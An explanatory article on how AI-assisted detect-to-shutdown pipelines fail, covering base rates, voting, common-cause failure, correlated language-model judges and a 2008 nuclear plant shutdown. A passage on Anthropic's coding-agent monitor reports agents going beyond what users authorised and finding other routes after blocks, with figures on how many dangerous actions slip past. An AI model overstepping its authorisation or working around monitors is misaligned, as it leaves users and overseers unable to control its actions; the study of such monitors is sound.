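# Failure modes of AI pipelines that run from anomaly detection to shutdown

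## What is a detect-to-shutdown pipeline, and where is one used?

A detect-to-shutdown pipeline is a chain of five stages, each acting on the output of the one before, that starts from a measurement and can end by switching off a machine, a server or a program. One component detects an anomaly, another diagnoses its cause, a person or a model approves a response, an actuator carries out the shutdown, and a log records what happened. Operators build these pipelines largely because trouble can spread faster than people can respond. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes how an incident in a large cloud network can cascade within seconds, while human investigation and repair take minutes to hours.

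Machine-learning models are most often used in the detection and diagnosis stages. In some newer systems, they also approve the action or carry it out. The pipeline can fail even when each stage works acceptably well when tested alone.

### The five stages

| Stage | What it receives | What it decides | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Telemetry: the measurements, logs and traces that a system emits about itself | Whether the behaviour is abnormal | An alarm, with a time and a severity |
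| Diagnosis | The alarm, further telemetry, past cases | Which condition produced the symptoms | A named cause, ideally with its evidence and uncertainty |
| Approval | The named cause and a proposed response | Whether the response should go ahead | A permission or a refusal |
| Shutdown | The permission and a target | Very little, beyond whether it can execute the command | A changed state of the world, and a confirmation |
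| Logging | The outputs of the other stages | What to keep | A record for whoever investigates later |

Engineers divide these stages differently. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides the handling of incidents in online services into detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. Triage groups related alerts into one incident and assigns it to an owner, and localisation ranks the components most likely to contain the cause. Both belong to diagnosis in the five-stage scheme. The paper treats approval as part of a layer of checks around any action that changes the running system, rather than as a separate stage.

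They define a root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain of causes that an operator could have acted on. It need not be in the component with the most abnormal readings, since symptoms often appear far from where the trouble began.

They also observe that a system may perform well at one stage and still give the next an unsuitable input. Researchers commonly score localisation by whether the true source of the anomaly appears among the first few candidates, say the first five. A method can do very well on that measure and be of little help to someone who has to pick one machine to stop. The point where one stage passes its output to the next is called a handoff, and a good score for the stage on either side is weak evidence that the handoff works.

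### An example: the compressor

In an invented example, a compressor feeds gas to a reactor at a chemical plant. Sensors on the compressor's bearings send vibration readings to a detection model that has learned what normal running looks like. When the model flags unusual vibration, a diagnosis model compares the pattern with past cases and attributes it to a failing bearing. The shift supervisor gets a message that identifies the bearing and recommends stopping the compressor, and approves the stop. The control system stops the compressor, the reactor loses its gas supply, and the plant loses the batch inside. A log entry records the alarm, the diagnosis, the approval and the stop.

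If the bearing was about to fail, the plant has given up a batch to save a compressor, and possibly the people near it. But suppose the bearing was sound and a loose sensor mount caused the reading. The detection model correctly flagged the pattern as unusual. The diagnosis model had no category for loose mounts, and a failing bearing was the best fit among its available categories. The supervisor received a plausible message from a system that was usually right, and the actuator worked correctly. The plant lost the batch unnecessarily, even though no stage had obviously failed.

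### False shutdown and missed shutdown

The loose mount led to a false shutdown, one that no fault justified, which engineers call a spurious trip. The opposite error is a missed shutdown, or failure on demand, in which the pipeline fails to act in time on a real fault.

A false alarm at the detection stage causes a false shutdown only if neither diagnosis nor approval stops it. A missed shutdown can start at any stage. The detector may miss the anomaly, the diagnosis model may attribute it to something harmless, the supervisor may reject the shutdown, or the actuator may jam. A shutdown can also fail because every stage produces the right result but the process takes too long.

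Reducing missed faults tends to increase false shutdowns, and vice versa, because sound and faulty machines produce overlapping readings. Suppose a healthy compressor can vibrate at up to 5 millimetres per second, while one with a failing bearing vibrates at 4 or more. An alarm set at 4 catches every failing bearing but also stops some healthy machines. Setting it above 5 avoids those false shutdowns but misses bearings in the early stages of failure. Any setting in between gives some of each error. Which error is preferable depends on the cost of a lost batch compared with that of a wrecked compressor, so engineers cannot choose the setting from vibration data alone.

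Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. A second sensor on a separate mount would have exposed the loose one. The other common way to get better evidence is to wait for more readings, but this delays the shutdown, and a correct shutdown that comes after the bearing has seized counts as a missed one.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

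A crack in a compressor bearing is thus a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. Once active, it produces an error, such as a shaft running out of true. If the shaft gets bad enough, the compressor no longer delivers gas at the required pressure, which is a failure. Many errors never lead to failure, either because redundancy in the system absorbs them or because the affected part of the state turns out not to matter. The word "adjudged" implies that someone has to decide which condition to call the fault, and in a detect-to-shutdown pipeline the diagnosis stage makes that decision.

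The same vocabulary applies to the pipeline itself. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a detecting mechanism can fail in two ways. It can signal a loss of function when none has occurred, which is a false alarm, or it can fail to signal one that has occurred. They also explain that when component A supplies component B, a failure of A reaches B as an external fault. In the compressor case, the loose mount is a fault in the sensing equipment, the wrong reading is an error, and the false alarm is a failure of the detection stage. The diagnosis model receives that false alarm as a bad input and wrongly identifies a sound bearing as the cause. This failure then reaches the supervisor as a faulty input.

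Their terms make a false shutdown hard to classify. They define a service shutdown as an intentional halt by an authorised entity, and a service outage as the period of incorrect service that follows a failure. Judged by its log, the compressor stop was a shutdown because somebody with authority ordered it, but it was as bad as an outage for whoever was waiting for the batch.

Stopping isn't automatically safe, either. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent. A failure is minor if the harm it does is about as large as the benefit of the service it interrupts. A compressor that stops whenever its condition is uncertain is therefore fail-safe only as long as the harm from stopping it is minor in this sense.

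### How far, and for how long, a shutdown can be undone

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. Most shutdowns are only partly reversible. Rollback restores the state that existed before an action. Compensation is a second action that may offset the damage when rollback is impossible. Restarting the compressor rolls back the stop, but it does not restore the lost batch. The plant can compensate its customer by buying the same chemical elsewhere.

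Whether the consequences of a shutdown can be reversed depends as much on timing as on the kind of action. If the reactor can go five minutes without gas, a supervisor who discovers the loose mount in the second minute can restart the compressor and lose little. Restarting it in the tenth minute is just as easy, but it saves only the next batch because the current one is already lost.

A harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had a model grade sessions of its coding assistant from 0 to 10. A fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking a company's entire source code, scored 10. The scale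 combines how bad an action is with how permanent it is, although the two don't always go together. Deleted database rows may be restored within the hour if a recent backup exists, while an overwritten scratch file may be lost permanently but not matter to anyone.

Software can usually be stopped more gently than a chemical plant. The monitor described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) can pause a model's session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately conservative. OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often, and says this has not weakened the protection. A false pause mostly wastes time, so an over-cautious setting is easier to tolerate than it would be at a reactor.

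### Three settings

In cloud operations, the pipeline stops a server, a network device or a faulty software release. Malik, who works at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, describes a system for its network. An intake agent classifies the incoming signal, a planning agent picks the likeliest root cause and writes a plan with conditions for aborting it, an execution agent carries out the plan and records each action, and a verification agent checks the result and triggers a rollback if the check fails. Before any action, the system works out the blast radius, meaning how much of the network the action could affect, and whether there is enough spare equipment to cover the loss of the device. Actions above a set limit go to a human. Malik reports that the system resolves over 90 per cent of incidents of well-understood types by itself, and that it acts needlessly in fewer than 5 per cent of cases,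 none of them visible to customers. He gives no incident counts, so the number of needless actions is unknown. Cloud operators have a clear advantage over chemical plant operators because another device can often take over from the one they switch off.

Industrial plants are already heavily automated, mostly with technology much older than today's AI. Programmable logic controllers, which are small rugged computers, run the machinery, and supervisory systems known as SCADA let operators monitor and control the process from a control room. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes these systems sharply from AI agents, which in industry today mostly recommend actions, route work to technicians and coordinate records between systems. It cites a 2026 qualitative study in which many organisations still struggled to verify the output of such agents and to judge whether they were ready for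 production. In the compressor example, too, models detect and diagnose the problem but a person decides what to do, because a bad recommendation can damage equipment or injure people working nearby.

The newest use is monitoring AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out its own steps, such as running commands or deleting files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. Routine steps, such as reading files, skip review. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no verdict on every other step. If it flags a step, the model does a slower review, reasoning before it decides. When the monitor blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and calls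 in the user, or terminates the process if no user is present. One model handles detection, diagnosis and approval in these two passes. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

Anthropic's figures from a working system show the trade-off between blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones, though they count blocked actions, not full shutdowns. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, and adding the slower review cut that to 0.4 per cent. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, adding the review raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6 to 17 per cent. The review cannot lower this share, because it receives only the actions that the filter has already flagged and can only release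 them or keep them blocked. The size of the increase is less certain, because 17 per cent of 52 is about nine actions.

### Fixed automation, advice and agents

People use "automation" for arrangements that differ greatly in who decides. Fixed automation follows a rule that an engineer wrote in advance, such as a relay that stops the compressor whenever vibration stays above a limit for three seconds. Anybody can read the rule and predict what it will do. The relay will also stop the compressor every time a loose sensor mount produces the same reading, because the rule doesn't account for mounts.

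An advisory model replaces the written rule with a judgement learned from data and leaves the action to a person. It can pick up patterns that no engineer thought to write down, but the basis for its advice is harder to inspect, and the protection it offers depends on what the person does with that advice.

An agent decides after each piece of evidence whether to run another query, test a hypothesis, act, hand over to a human or stop, whereas the fixed pipelines that Zhao and colleagues describe take every incident along the same path through the same models. After the vibration alarm, an agent might compare the suspect sensor with its neighbour, check the bearing temperature and find the loose mount. It might also decide too early that the bearing is at fault and use its remaining queries to confirm that. Zhao and colleagues attribute this weakness to poor handling of competing hypotheses.

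A system that can investigate a problem isn't necessarily allowed to act on it. Zhao and colleagues grade systems by the strongest thing they do without a new human decision. The grades run from scoring data, through giving advice, running read-only investigations and carrying out an action that a person has approved, to executing reversible actions that policy has approved beforehand. Using a larger model or producing a more fluent explanation doesn't raise a system's grade. More evidence can make an agent surer of its diagnosis without giving it permission to take more actions. Only two of the 22 language-model systems in their audit could change anything in the systems they monitored.

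The compressor pipeline would be one grade below the top of Zhao and colleagues' scale if the control system carries out the stop after the supervisor approves it. Without the supervisor, the same two models would shut down the plant on their own, though they would be no more accurate than before. The top grade would not cover that arrangement because it includes only reversible actions, and a lost batch cannot be recovered.

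## How do small errors at each stage add up to a wrong shutdown?

A common way to estimate a chain's reliability is to multiply the reliabilities of its stages. If each of five stages is right 95 per cent of the time, the chain is right about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same calculation to language models on long tasks. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a model would finish 90.4 per cent of ten-step tasks without an error, but only 36.6 per cent of hundred-step tasks.

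The multiplication assumes that the stages err independently, no later stage corrects an earlier one, and there is only one kind of error. None of these assumptions holds in a detect-to-shutdown pipeline, so 77 per cent is a poor guide to how often it will stop a healthy machine.

### What the multiplication leaves out

*Odds Law* (2026) gives limits on the reliability of any chain in which every stage has to be right. The chain can't be more reliable than its worst stage, and its failure rate can't exceed the sum of the stages' failure rates. These limits hold even if the stages' errors aren't independent, meaning that a mistake at one stage makes a mistake at another more or less likely. If five stages are each right 95 per cent of the time, all five will therefore be right together between 75 and 95 per cent of the time. The chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time if all five stages fail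 on the same cases, and 75 per cent if no two fail on the same case.

Measured success rates can be higher or lower than the product of the rates for each stage. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on chains of up to 20 linked tasks that required calls to other software. On the 20-task chains, leaving out those that no model passed, about 74 per cent of runs succeeded, which is 33 percentage points more than the product of the pass rates on the separate tasks. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last task and the earlier tasks it depends on, so an agent can skip some of the 20.

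*Planner-as-Router* (2026) reports the opposite from a small pilot, where the success rate was 25 per cent but the product of the stages' separate success rates predicted 77.5 per cent. Overlap between errors cannot explain a drop that large if each stage stays as accurate as it was alone. Either the stages did worse on each other's output than on clean test inputs, or the small sample and a confound the paper acknowledges distorted the comparison. Some other evidence suggests that one error makes the next more likely. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), edits by the coding agent SWE-agent eventually succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent after a failed edit. Harder tasks may account for some of that difference.

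Later stages can also repair earlier errors, or spoil correct work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) models a check after each step using four rates. The check flags a share *c* of errors and repairs a share *r* of those it flags. It also wrongly flags a share *f* of correct steps, and damages a share *b* of these by "correcting" them. A step that was right with probability *p* then comes out right with probability

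p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Suppose a step is right 95 per cent of the time, and a later check flags 60 per cent of errors and repairs half of those it flags. If the check also flags 10 per cent of correct steps and makes a fifth of those wrong, accuracy falls from 95 to 94.6 per cent. The check repairs 30 per cent of wrong steps and damages only 2 per cent of correct ones, but accuracy still falls because there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one.

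The most misleading assumption about shutdowns is that there is only one kind of error, when a pipeline can either shut down unnecessarily or miss a shutdown that was needed. Detection, diagnosis and approval each filter the alarms in turn, and any of them can discard a false alarm or a real fault. Adding a filter therefore reduces false shutdowns but increases missed ones. Anthropic's slower review made the same trade-off with blocked actions.

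A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a detector misses faults or raises false alarms. If only one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 per cent of the time but misses every fault. Zhao and colleagues list different measures for different stages, such as false-alert rate and delay for detection, ranking accuracy for localisation, and recovery and side effects for mitigation. Multiplying these measures together doesn't give a meaningful probability.

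### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

The calculation for the compressor has to start from the base rate, the share of checks in which a real fault is present before anyone considers an alarm. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000. The detector catches 95 per cent of faults and raises an alarm on 1 per cent of healthy readings. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm)

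A company that checks 100 compressors every hour makes a million checks in about fourteen months. If 100 of those checks involve a real fault, the detector catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 1 per cent of the other 999,900 checks, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.9 per cent, are real.

The diagnosis model then confirms 95 per cent of the real alarms and 10 per cent of the false ones. A supervisor reviews the alarms it confirms. A careful supervisor and a lax one would both pass 98 per cent of the real cases, but the careful one would pass 20 per cent of the false cases and the lax one 90 per cent.

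| Point in the chain | Real faults remaining | False cases remaining | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After detection | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After diagnosis | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| After careful approval | 88 | 200 | 31% |
| After lax approval | 88 | 900 | 8.9% |

Even with the careful supervisor, about two in three shutdowns are false, and the company stops a healthy compressor roughly every other day. The pipeline also misses nearly 12 of the 100 real faults, because each stage discards a few.

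Odds, the ratio of real to false cases, give the same result. Each stage multiplies the odds by the rate at which it passes real cases divided by the rate at which it passes false ones. The detector multiplies them by 95, the diagnosis model by 9.5 and the careful supervisor by 4.9. The lax supervisor multiplies them by 1.09, which is hardly better than having no supervisor. Finding out how often human approvers behave like one or the other requires measurement.

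The error rate for each stage must come from the cases that reach that stage. A diagnosis model may correctly reject nearly all ordinary healthy readings and still mistake most loose sensor mounts for failing bearings, because the two produce similar readings. If the detector mainly sends it readings from loose mounts, a 10 per cent error rate measured on ordinary readings is far too low.

People often neglect the base rate when they judge an alarm, an error that psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns that, in the monitoring of physical structures, people take a positive result from a seemingly accurate system to mean that damage is likely. They confuse the false-positive rate with the probability that an alarm is false. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the false-positive rate as the probability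 of an alarm when nothing is wrong. For the compressor, that rate is 1 per cent, but the probability that nothing is wrong when there is an alarm is 99 per cent.

Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer intrusions in 2000. As *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) recounts, he argued that effective intrusion detection needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. In the compressor example, if the detector caught every fault but raised as many false alarms, the share of alarms that were real would rise only from 0.94 to 0.99 per cent. Cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of healthy readings instead would raise that share to 8.7 per cent.

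### How likely must a fault be to justify a shutdown?

A 31 per cent chance of a fault may sound too low to justify stopping a plant, but the answer depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, C_false the cost of stopping a healthy machine and C_missed the cost of failing to stop a faulty one. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_missed. Stopping is cheaper when

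p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a lost batch costs $200,000 and a wrecked compressor costs $2 million, the threshold for shutting down is 200,000 / 2,200,000, or 9.1 per cent. The $2 million must cover only the extra loss from failing to stop in time, because a correct shutdown also loses a batch.

A bare alarm, at 0.9 per cent, is far below this threshold, and a confirmed diagnosis, at 8.3 per cent, is just below it. A case that the careful supervisor has passed is well above it, at 31 per cent. A case that the lax supervisor has passed is still slightly below it, at 8.9 per cent, so shutting down in that case loses money on average.

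Over the million checks, the company would wreck a hundred compressors and lose $200 million without the pipeline. With the pipeline and the careful supervisor, it would lose about $63 million, $40 million of it from false shutdowns and $23 million from missed faults. With the lax supervisor, it would lose about $203 million, slightly more than with no pipeline. If the diagnosis model acted without a supervisor, the company would lose about $219 million.

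The threshold for a shutdown depends on how much loss a fault could cause. If a seizing compressor could injure people and the company put the loss at $20 million, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, and an alarm alone would almost justify a shutdown. The probability that a fault is real also depends on how common faults are. At one fault in 1,000 checks, a confirmed diagnosis is correct 47 per cent of the time, so the company could act on it without a supervisor. At one in 100,000, even a fault that the careful supervisor approves is real only 4 per cent of the time, and shutting down isn't worth it. The same detector, model and supervisor can therefore save money at one plant and waste it at another. Zhao and colleagues similarly reject any single accuracy measure for the whole process, partly because a system's usefulness depends on the consequences of a wrong action.

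The formula compares only stopping now with carrying on. If the operator can wait a minute for another reading or reduce the load on the compressor, either may be better than both. The formula also needs an accurate probability. When a diagnosis model gives 95 per cent confidence that a bearing is failing, that figure may reflect how well the data match the fault pattern without accounting for how rare failing bearings are.

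### Voting between several checks

A pipeline can run several checks on the same machine at once, instead of filtering cases one after another, and shut the machine down if enough checks call for it. A one-of-two rule acts if either check calls for a shutdown, a two-of-two rule requires both, and a two-of-three rule requires any two.

A single check calls for a false shutdown with probability *s* and misses a real fault with probability *m*. The formulas assume that the checks err independently. Under a two-of-three rule, a false shutdown happens when exactly two checks are wrong, with probability 3s²(1 − s), or when all three are, with probability s³. The total is 3s² − 2s³. The other formulas are derived in the same way. The last two columns use the compressor detector's rates, 1 per cent for *s* and 5 per cent for *m*.

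| Rule | False shutdown | Missed shutdown | False, in numbers | Missed, in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | s | m | 1% | 5% |
| One of two | 2s − s² | m² | 1.99% | 0.25% |
| Two of two | s² | 2m − m² | 0.01% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 3s² − 2s³ | 3m² − 2m³ | 0.03% | 0.73% |

One-of-two voting nearly doubles false shutdowns but misses very few faults, while two-of-two voting nearly doubles missed faults but causes very few false shutdowns. Two-of-three voting reduces both errors. If the three detectors were independent, 25 per cent of the alarms confirmed by at least two of them would be real, compared with 0.9 per cent for a single detector. That percentage is almost as high as with a diagnosis model and a careful supervisor together, and the vote would miss fewer than 1 per cent of faults, while the model and supervisor would miss nearly 12 per cent.

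### Common-cause failure

These benefits shrink quickly when several checks fail together because they share data, a model, an assumption or a power supply. Engineers call this common-cause failure and usually quantify it with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that disable the whole group of components. The remaining failures affect only that component. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) attributes the beta factor to Fleming and describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics.

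If three checks each fail 5 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, a two-of-three vote fails in about 0.7 per cent of cases. If instead a fifth of each check's failures are shared by all three, the checks all fail together in 1 per cent of cases, and so the vote fails too. In the remaining 99 per cent, each check fails independently about 4 per cent of the time, which adds roughly another 0.5 per cent. The vote then fails in about 1.5 per cent of cases, twice as often as it would if all failures were independent.

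Adding more checks to a vote cannot remove the failures they share. With a three-of-five vote, the failure rate would be about 0.1 per cent if the checks failed independently. If a fifth of their failures are shared, the rate is 1.1 per cent, and no number of extra checks can bring it below 1 per cent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives a similar lower limit for repeated answers from a language model. In its illustrative example, the limit is 0.7 per cent for a 5.5 per cent failure rate and a correlation of 0.12 between answers.

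A beta of 0.2 is pessimistic for hardware, but not extreme. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a checklist for estimating beta that gives 0.3 when every category gets the worst score.

False alarms and missed faults may have different shared causes, so *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) assigns a separate common-cause factor to each way a component can fail. For the compressor, shared false alarms do more damage than shared missed faults. If a fifth of the three detectors' false alarms and missed faults are shared, the vote's false-alarm rate rises from 0.03 to 0.22 per cent, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 25 to about 4 per cent. That is below the 9.1 per cent threshold, so a vote that seemed to justify a shutdown by itself no longer does. Three sensors on one loose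 mount would be worse, since nearly all their false alarms would be shared.

The voter, the component that counts the votes, can fail too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the failure probability of a voting system as v + (1 − v)F, where *v* is the probability that the voter fails and *F* is the probability that too many of the checks fail. Adding checks therefore can't make the system fail less often than its voter.

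### Several language models reading the same context

One way to strengthen diagnosis or approval is to ask several language models and act on the majority. Measurements show that even models from different companies share many of their errors, though they have no obvious common source of faults, such as a mount shared by three sensors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 cases with known solutions. The models averaged 92 per cent accuracy. When one of them was wrong, another was also wrong with probability 0.64, which is 7.7 times the usual rate. The correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ between *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

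n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three models it gives 1.41. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, whereas three independent judges of the same accuracy would have reached about 98 per cent. On another 300 cases, about safety, the majority was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the average single model. Using models from different providers helped little, because they shared about as many errors as models from the same provider.

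If the same 0.64 applied to approving shutdowns, a second opinion would be much less valuable. Suppose a model as good as the careful supervisor approves the compressor cases, and a second, equally good model must also agree. If their errors were independent, 68 per cent of the resulting shutdowns would be justified, up from 31 per cent. If the second model had a 0.64 chance of repeating the first one's error, only about 41 per cent would be justified. However, Hossain and colleagues measured preferences between texts, and the correlation could be higher or lower for vibration readings.

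Other studies also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and found that their nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. Kohli took the majority view of a hundred people as the correct answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. This is less of a concern in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which used law exams with fixed answers. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time.

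Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models were wrong more often, and the mixed group's majority vote scored 91.5 per cent, below the 93.3 per cent of the three leading models alone.

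Voting can still be worthwhile. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs written by coding agents, and every possible group of three, on a million inputs. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority of three on 131, even though the programs shared some faults. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models extract hazard statements from web pages about nine chemicals, and voting corrected 36 of the 37 errors that a single model made. The remaining error got through when one model's answer was lost and the other two had to agree. But the best of the three models made no errors, so voting protected against choosing a bad model but didn't clearly improve on a good one. An operator who doesn't know which model is best for a particular plant may find that protection worth having.

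Requiring several models to approve a shutdown doesn't protect against errors in data they all read. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) counts the fewest separate faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. If three of five reviewers must approve, and three read the same stale telemetry, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise that number, since the original three can still approve by themselves. The analysis is theoretical, supported by simulations, and doesn't establish how often real reviewers accept bad data.

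Three different models that all read the compressor's loose sensor have only one source of evidence. Two copies of a single model would protect better against that fault if one read the vibration sensor, the other read the bearing temperature, and both had to agree. The copies would still share any blind spot in the model.

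## How do false and missing alarms start, by accident or by attack?

An anomaly detector's error rates apply only to the conditions under which they were measured. The compressor detector's 1 per cent false-alarm rate depends on the machine running as it did when the rate was measured, the sensor working properly and nobody tampering with the readings. If any of these conditions no longer holds, the rate can rise tenfold even though the detector has not changed.

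### How an anomaly detector works

Most detectors combine a model of normal behaviour, a score and a threshold. The model describes the readings to expect from a healthy machine, the score measures how far a new reading departs from them, and a score above the threshold raises an alarm. In the simplest version, the model is just the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of past healthy readings, and a new reading *x* gets the score

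score = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose the healthy compressor vibrates at 3 millimetres per second on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold of 2.3 standard deviations above the average puts the alarm at 4.15 millimetres per second. If the readings follow a normal distribution, about 1 per cent of healthy ones exceed that.

More elaborate detectors replace the mean with a learned model. Some predict the next reading from the compressor's speed, load and recent history, and use the prediction error as the score. Others use a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct healthy readings, in the hope that it will reconstruct unfamiliar patterns badly. In both cases the score measures how unusual a reading is, not how dangerous, so a harmless change of lubricant can score higher than a cracked bearing.

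### Accidental failures

A common cause of false alarms is drift, in which healthy behaviour moves away from what the model learned. Suppose engineers run the compressor slightly faster, and its average vibration rises from 3 to 3.5 millimetres per second. About 10 per cent of healthy readings now exceed the old alarm level. With one fault in every 10,000 checks, the share of alarms that are real falls from 0.9 to about 0.1 per cent.

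Cloud services change much more often than compressors. Zhao and colleagues describe how schedulers and autoscalers, the programs that decide where software runs and in how many copies, keep changing which running copies provide a service. A detector trained on the traffic of four copies may flag all eight as abnormally quiet after an autoscaler doubles their number. Engineers can feed planned changes into the detector and relax its threshold for a while after each one, but it may then miss a faulty software release, which is also a planned change.

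Retraining the model on recent data deals with drift but can make it miss slow faults. Suppose the detector uses the average of the last 30 days as its mean, and a worn bearing adds 0.02 millimetres per second of vibration each day. After 100 days, vibration has risen from 3 to 5, well into the dangerous range. But the moving average is never more than about 0.3 behind, so a typical reading scores only 0.6 and the alarm does not go off. A second, fixed baseline would reveal the trend but cause more false alarms after legitimate changes.

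A fault can also be present in the data used to set the normal range. If the bearing was already worn when engineers collected the "healthy" data, they might have recorded a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7, raising the alarm threshold from 4.15 to 5. A detector can also miss a reading that is abnormal only in context. Vibration of 3.8 may be normal at full load but a sign of trouble at half load, and a detector that measures only vibration gives both a score of 1.6. Adding load to the model separates the two cases if the training data include enough healthy running at each load.

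Sensor faults can cause both false and missing alarms. The loose mount caused a false one, whereas a sensor stuck at 3 millimetres per second would give a score of zero for as long as it was stuck, whatever the bearing did. Real vibration always fluctuates a little, so a simple check for readings that never change would catch this fault, but a detector that looks only for high values would miss it.

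Some failures begin with one real fault that sets off too many alarms. When a compressor stops, gas pressure drops, the reactor temperature shifts and equipment downstream loses its supply. If 40 of those readings cross their thresholds within a minute, the supervisor has to find one fault among 41 alarms, including the compressor's own. The strongest alarm may not come from the source of the problem. Zhao and colleagues note that retries and queues can make a downstream service look more anomalous than the component where the problem began. Grouping related alarms makes them easier to read, but a group that is too broad can hide a second, unrelated fault. Counting alarms as votes for a shutdown is a worse mistake, because 40 consequences of one event are hardly more evidence than one.

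### Missing data and the Hatch shutdown

Telemetry often has gaps. In cloud systems, Zhao and colleagues trace them to sampling, aggregated measurements, missing logs and unsynchronized clocks. Software has to fill these gaps with some value, and the choice can determine whether an alarm sounds. If it fills them with zeros, a detector for high vibration can miss a real fault, while a detector for low water can raise a false alarm because zero indicates an empty vessel. If it repeats the last reading, it hides any change that occurs during the gap.

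The usual example of missing data being treated as a sign of danger is the automatic shutdown of Unit 2 at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia on 7 March 2008, which did not involve AI. According to a *Washington Post* story reposted by the trade site Control Global, an engineer installed a software update on a business-network computer that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems. The update was meant to synchronise the data on the two systems. When the computer rebooted, it reset the data on the control system, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel. The shutdown lasted 48 hours, according to another copy of the story on the mailing list Information Security News.

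By contrast, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) describes a water level that really fell. Unit 2 lost its feedwater, which replaces the water a reactor boils off, and shut down automatically when the level reached 3 inches above the gauge's zero mark. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero, which was still about 90 inches above the top of the fuel. Emergency systems that started at 35 inches below zero restored it. The notice lists the cause of the lost feedwater as under investigation and does not mention software.

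The two accounts are compatible if the reset data led the control system to cut off the feedwater. The missing data would then have caused a real drop in water, and the shutdown would have been the correct response. This reading also fits the statement by a spokeswoman for Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, that the emergency systems had performed as designed. A second, independent water gauge might have prevented the false shutdown that the newspaper described, but in the regulator's account it would only have confirmed that the water was low. The mistake in that case happened earlier, when a control system acted on values it should have treated as unknown.

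The regulator's report also describes frozen data at Unit 4 of the Turkey Point nuclear plant in Florida that same evening. An operator noticed that some of the computer displays in the control room had stopped updating, and rebooting them did not help. An automated detector that keeps receiving the last value can miss the problem unless someone has programmed it to check the age of its data.

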